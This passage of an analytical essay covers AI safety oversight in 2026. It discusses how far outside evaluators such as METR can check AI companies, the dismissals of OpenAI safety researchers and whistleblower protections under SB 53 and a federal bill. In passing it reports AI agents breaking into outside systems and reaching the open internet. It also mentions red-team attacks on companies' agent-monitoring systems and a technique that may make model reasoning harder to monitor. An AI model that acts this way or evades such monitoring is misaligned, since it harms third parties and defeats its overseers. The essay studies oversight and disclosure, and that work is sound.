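Many people acted on the November assessment without seeing the evidence. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the assessment led many to expect powerful AI sooner, and regrets the redactions.

Readers could check part of the evidence. METR published its analysis of Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks, which found that the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Under other reasonable choices of method, the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and it was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. To accept "about twice", or AI's 80% share, readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement of the evidence that Anthropic removed, and METR said that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

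How much to trust an evaluator depends partly on whether its verdict is good or bad news for the company. Suppose a reader thinks there is an even chance that a company's safeguards are weak. An evaluator who sees everything criticises weak safeguards 80% of the time, and wrongly criticises sound ones 10% of the time. If the evaluator approves, the chance that the safeguards are weak falls to

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 18%

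If the evaluator criticises them, the chance rises to 89%.

If the company instead chooses what the evaluator reads, the evaluator might catch weak safeguards only 40% of the time. After an approval, the chance that the safeguards are weak would still be 40%, so the reader would learn very little from it. After a criticism, the chance would be 80%, nearly as high as before. Limited access therefore weakens an evaluator's approvals much more than its criticisms.

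By this reasoning, the October reviewers' doubts about Anthropic's monitoring deserve more weight than their agreement that the risk was low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) deserves similar weight because it found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its own conclusion. The finding that research has doubled in speed is harder to classify, because it alarms people who worry about losing control of AI but may please customers who want the fastest-improving model.

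Cotra, who took part in the OpenAI investigation, thinks evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that readers have to trust only their honesty and not their judgement. She gives three reasons. Companies mostly learn about each other's safety work from public documents, because sharing it privately with a competitor is legally and socially awkward. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from moving fast, can't contribute without evidence. And if evaluators publish only verdicts, nobody can tell which evaluators are incompetent or too friendly to the companies.

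Her first reason conflicts with Anthropic's. Evidence detailed enough for rivals to copy a safety practice is useful to everyone, but Anthropic wants to withhold evidence that would let them copy a way of speeding up research. The OpenAI investigation could come fairly close to her ideal because it was mostly about how agents misbehave, but the November assessment couldn't because it was about the speed of research itself.

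The public sometimes needs only a reviewer's conclusions, not the evidence behind them. According to METR's list of updates, in March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses, and in October METR and Redwood did the same at OpenAI. The companies needed the details to repair those systems, but the public mainly needed to know that the weaknesses existed and, later, whether the companies had fixed them.

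### Access that a company can withdraw

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it isn't independent, doesn't have enough staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. An accountant with close personal ties to the people being audited would normally have to step aside.

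METR's work at OpenAI shows how this dependence can affect a report. Wijk and colleagues admit in a footnote that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced their drafting, editing and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions. The admission is unusually honest, but readers can't tell which sentences would otherwise have been more critical, and a redaction statement doesn't cover softened wording.

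The objections about money and staff have reasonable answers. METR doesn't take payment for these assessments, though it accepts free use of the companies' models, worth about $400,000 in the OpenAI investigation. In August it announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, so it doesn't need the companies' fees. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access much like an employee's, and that SecureBio and Accenture were also working with it as evaluators. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the METR team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis.

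Outside review can also help before the reviewers write anything, because a company may find missed incidents while preparing its records for them. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic noticed a set that its July search had missed. They contained a fourth break-in, from January 2026, earlier than the three it had already disclosed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, though METR hadn't demanded this, and found no other incidents as serious.

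Gyges's point about authority has no good answer yet. Dario Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors, while Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. METR could then say publicly that it had lost access, which would embarrass Anthropic, but METR still couldn't see the files.

Each additional reader also adds a way for secrets to leak. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public AI models and later probed its systems for weaknesses. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. But an evaluator that holds several companies' secrets is an obvious target, which is a fair argument for letting it read the most dangerous material only on the company's premises.

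From January 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year and give it all the material reasonably necessary for the audit. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the company or be paid based on what it finds. But it checks only whether the company wrote, published and followed its own safety procedures, and doesn't have to judge whether the models are safe.

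The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days. It must keep the full version for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterwards, and state officials can ask to see it. An official who suspects that a redaction hides something embarrassing rather than dangerous could then compare the two copies without relying on the company's goodwill.

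## What employees may reveal, and what happens when they do

An auditor or evaluator can read only what a company hands over, but an employee may know what was left out. If the company doesn't disclose it, the employee has to decide whether to tell anyone, and that depends a good deal on whether they trust the people who could act on the information.

### Why Snowden avoided the New York Times

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave documents about the agency's mass surveillance to reporters working for the Guardian and the Washington Post. He didn't trust the New York Times because it had held the wiretapping story for more than a year. Abramson (2014), in *Jill Abramson on putting the public interest first*, recalls that Snowden was still angry about the delay and wanted to punish the paper, which she was running by then.

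Because the Times withheld a secret in 2004, it had no say over the release of a much larger set nine years later. Risen had already taken the wiretapping story out of the paper's control by putting it in his book. According to WGBH, he recalls that his editors were furious and thought him insubordinate. But they could no longer choose when the story came out. Withholding information can therefore lead to its release through a channel over which those who wanted it withheld have less control.

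Snowden's case supports only part of this lesson. The delay affected where he took the documents, but he objected to the surveillance itself and would presumably have leaked them anyway. His new outlets weren't careless. Abramson writes that the Guardian rightly cut pages from an NSA training manual, and that Snowden said he had chosen documents to avoid needlessly harming intelligence gathering. One case also can't show how often this happens, because a source who gives up after an editor holds a story usually leaves no public record.

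An employee of an AI company who trusts no editor could, for example, post internal files online without anyone checking them first, which would be much riskier than what Snowden did.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact for it.

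On 9 October OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and that an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information (ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)). The company also told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)).

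The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, had published their own account a day before that statement, in a letter to OpenAI's safety committees titled *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They don't believe their dealings with outsiders went beyond what their jobs required. Korbak says OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni had been negotiating with other companies over commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable by people. According to the letter, board members and senior executives knew about this, and he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

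Wang, by contrast, says the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and the letter says she later asked IT to remove it, but IT didn't. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes.

The public doesn't know what information OpenAI thinks the three fired safety team members mishandled, who received it, or which policies the company thinks they broke. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct but gave no specific reasons. METR declined to comment to NPR.

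The most useful disagreement is about the rules. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the letter says the company was developing them "in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation. Dated copies of the policies would largely settle this, but the three could still have broken a real rule that OpenAI seldom enforces against people who don't talk to outsiders. To rule that out, someone independent would have to compare these dismissals with how the company treated similar breaches.

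OpenAI may have good reasons not to discuss former employees in public. But it could publish its rules on talking to evaluators, as the letter asks, without revealing anything about the three or the information involved. In an internal memo, an unnamed research leader said the company "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations and doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns. That won't reassure employees much if they still can't tell which conversations are safe.

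Outsiders have had the same trouble with earlier cases. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, said the company reprimanded him for sending its board a memo about poor security, then dismissed him for a supposed leak that contained nothing secret. Zvi Mowshowitz warned in *OpenAI #8* that this was only Aschenbrenner's side, though OpenAI hadn't responded after more than a week. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch. It gave an unrelated reason, which she denies.

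Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concludes that for now AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. That is a little too strong, since outside researchers uncovered the attack on RubyGems and Hugging Face announced its own break-in, but it is closer to the truth for incidents that leave no victim or visible trace. At the end of October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers at the company, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

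Korbak and Balesni say, though, that they were sharing information as part of their work, not whistleblowing. Sharing information this way may be a more common way for staff to get into trouble.

Safety researchers themselves may dislike leaks. On 1 September, The Information published an article about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that might make its reasoning harder to monitor. In the letter, the three deny being the source and say the article undermined their work to get companies to limit such techniques.

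### A warning without secrets

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after four months at the company. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that he gave up his equity to say so. NPR reports that the Hugging Face break-in contributed to his resignation, so OpenAI's disclosure helped to prompt a warning from a rival's employee.

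A warning this general is very unlikely to help an attacker, and a company can hardly call it a leak. Two researchers still at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed with Coxon. Within three days, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action.

Ted Lieu promoted his bill for a "kill switch" in every AI system, Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee, and Bernie Sanders wanted to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Republican leaders showed little sign of urgency, and the House had only four working days left before the November elections.

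*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes what followed. Anthropic's chief executive called on the industry to slow down, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, and company leaders signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. But Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. Coxon probably deserves only part of the credit for the voluntary steps, because companies also disclosed new incidents that month, including breaches of government websites.

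The warning's weakness is that nobody could check it. A senior Democrat on one House committee told Solender "I think he's wrong", and said that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. Coxon's sacrifice is good evidence that he was sincere, but he could still have been mistaken, as many officials who warned the newspapers probably were. By contrast, after OpenAI described its break-in, Senator Hawley could send the company 16 questions about it.

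Employees can also warn the public together, and a company would find it much harder to dismiss hundreds of them than a few. In July more than a thousand staff at leading AI companies, 394 of them from OpenAI, signed an open letter calling for slower development.

### Whom California protects

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, so they are little help when a danger is legal. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this complaint in an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", and also objected to broad confidentiality agreements. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that one signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to promise never to criticise OpenAI. OpenAI backed down after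 press coverage.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, partly addresses the complaint. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the act works with the state's general whistleblower law and gives different employees different rights.

Any employee can report a suspected violation of SB 53 itself. A company violates the law by failing to report a critical safety incident on time, making a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risks, or not following its own published safety framework. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe a violation occurred, and can report it to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate.

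A smaller group, called covered employees, can also report dangers that break no law. These are employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". It is unclear who outside a company's safety team qualifies. The danger must be specific and substantial and come from a risk of catastrophe, with the same threshold of 50 people or $1 billion that applies to incident reports. A covered employee can report it to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or another covered employee who can investigate. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) points out that the law doesn't specify whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority.

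Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must update the person who made a report every month and brief directors every quarter, leaving out any director the report accuses.

The law has serious gaps. It leaves out most contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models, and it doesn't protect the staff of outside evaluators. Neither list of recipients includes the press. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. But an employee can sue for damages, and the law makes that easier by shifting part of the burden of proof to the company.

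A Google employee who knew in July 2026 that Gemini had entered three companies' systems might have thought the public should hear about it. If the incidents did no harm, SB 53 probably didn't require Google to report them, so its silence wasn't a violation. The incidents were also far from threatening 50 lives. The employee might still have been protected for telling a government agency that the break-ins violated a law against hacking, but SB 53 wouldn't have protected them for telling a reporter or the three companies.

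A company's own promises can fill part of this gap. If its safety framework commits it to disclosing such incidents within 30 days, any employee can report a missed deadline as a violation. But a cautious lawyer may therefore advise the company to promise less.

### The federal bill and the European channel

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in 2025, with support from both parties. It was still a bill in late August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues urged Congress to strengthen it.

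The bill would cover current employees, former employees and contractors. They could report violations of federal law, or a substantial and specific danger to public safety, health or national security, without having to show that 50 people might die. They could take their reports to any member of Congress. A company could not use a confidentiality agreement to punish someone for a protected report, and an employee who won a case could get their job back and double their lost pay.

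Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but find several gaps. It protects a report of danger only if the company has failed to "appropriately respond", so a company could cite almost any response as a defence. It doesn't cover violations of state laws such as SB 53, or people who work for outside evaluators. They suggest courts should presume retaliation when a company punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report.

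That presumption might not have helped Korbak. OpenAI dismissed him within about six weeks of METR's report on the break-in, but neither SB 53 nor the bill lists outside evaluators among the people an employee may safely tell.

The EU's AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers. In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, Ganz and Koch suggest that Americans might use it if no American agency has the expertise to understand them. Unlike SB 53, the EU's whistleblower directive also protects whistleblowers' relatives, which matters where couples often both work in AI. But European law may not stop an American company from dismissing an engineer employed in San Francisco.

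### Whether anyone expects the government to act

Ganz and Koch cite a survey of employees at leading AI companies by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that Koch founded. Every respondent was "not very confident" or "not confident at all" that the government would understand their concerns and act on them.

Ganz and Koch don't give the sample size, which matters a great deal for a figure of 100%. If n people chosen at random all give the same answer, we can be 95% confident that the true share is at least

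0.05^(1/n)

The true share could be as low as 55% with five respondents or 74% with ten, but would be at least 97% with 100. The respondents probably weren't a random sample, since people who answer a whistleblowing group's survey are likely to be more worried than their colleagues. The result suggests that distrust exists, but doesn't show how common it is.

The distrust has some basis. LawAI finds that California's Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and that the state's Attorney General has no clear mandate to act unless someone has broken the law. It also finds that no federal agency has established authority over catastrophic AI risks. The Attorney General's office has said, however, that it is hiring an AI expert.

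### The order of channels

The usual advice is to raise a concern inside the company first, then with a regulator, then with an outside evaluator, and with the press last. This order lets people who know the facts correct the employee's mistakes, and each step before the press reveals the secret to only a few more people.

| Who hears | Does SB 53 protect the employee? | Would the federal bill? | Where it fails |
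|---|---|---|---|
| Managers or the internal channel | Yes | Yes | They may have ordered the silence |
| California's Attorney General | Yes | Not clearly | May be unable to act on a legal danger |
| A member of Congress | Unclear | Yes | Can ask questions but can't order a fix |
| An outside evaluator | No | No | Depends on the company for access |
| The press | No | No | Can't easily check technical claims |

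Raising a concern internally can fail because of confusion as well as bad faith. OpenAI's staff saw agents reaching the open internet in May 2026, but the leaders who handled the July outage still didn't grasp the danger. Anonymity also gives little protection if only four people know about a test result, because their manager can guess who complained.

At the next two steps, the employee must choose between legal protection and expertise. The law protects an employee who reports to a state official, but the official may not understand the report. METR's staff would probably understand it at once, but an employee who approached them without permission could lose their job. Non-disclosure agreements can also stop an evaluator from passing a concern to a regulator or the public. California's legislators removed SB 53's protections for evaluators shortly before the bill passed. Restoring those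 protections would make reporting to an evaluator much more useful, as would adding approved evaluators to the list of protected recipients.

The order can also be too slow. In the earlier invented example, a developer's director instructs staff to keep a serious software flaw from the software's maintainers until a product launch on 1 March. If an engineer uses the internal channel on 14 January, the company owes them an update by about 14 February, and the directors might not hear of it until after the launch. Users would be exposed all that time to anyone else who found the flaw.

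The engineer could deal with this by setting deadlines, as security researchers do, and might give the company a week before going to the Attorney General, without waiting for the monthly update. But the best people to tell are the maintainers, who can fix the flaw and have no reason to publish it early. Neither the maintainers nor the victims of a break-in are on the list in SB 53 or in the federal bill. A law that protected employees who warn the people in immediate danger would do a lot of good while spreading the secret very little.

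### Going straight to the public

Gitau and colleagues want the federal bill to protect public disclosure when other reporting has failed, when it would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. These tests are sensible, but the futility test could easily justify too much public disclosure. If a catastrophic risk involves no violation of the law and no agency has clear power over it, an employee could call almost any report of it futile. The test will work better as regulators become more capable.

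An imminent danger justifies going public before trying other channels only if the public can do something about it. People can stop using a product that is leaking their data, or disconnect a vulnerable machine. They can't do much about a model's skill at designing pathogens, and an announcement might encourage imitators. An employee who knows of such a skill should be very reluctant to go public alone, given the unilateralist's curse.

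The case for allowing employees to disclose information is strongest when it concerns misconduct. Suppose managers have misled a regulator about a test, and the directors know but have done nothing. The employee then has good reason to distrust the company's account of the danger, and revealing that managers lied would not help an attacker.

Even then, a newspaper is usually a better choice than a post on social media, because the employee could be wrong about which details are harmless, and an editor gives a second opinion. Abramson dealt with more than a dozen White House requests to withhold stories, and thought the government's concerns were usually valid and worth considering. An experienced editor will therefore probably hear the company's objections before publishing. The employee may find that frustrating, and the editor may wait too long, as Keller arguably did.

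The public hardly ever needs operational detail, but the editor may, because they can't print a serious accusation without proof. In the invented case, the director's email proves that the order was given, but only the technical report proves that the flaw is real and serious. The editor could show the report to an independent security researcher, then publish the order and the researcher's conclusion without the report.

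The newspaper would have to guard the report well in the meantime. Abramson's reporters worked on Snowden's documents in a windowless storeroom under surveillance, with no mobile phones. Few newsrooms could take that much care with a working method for attacking hospitals, so an employee who has one should show it directly to the researcher and never give the newspaper a copy.
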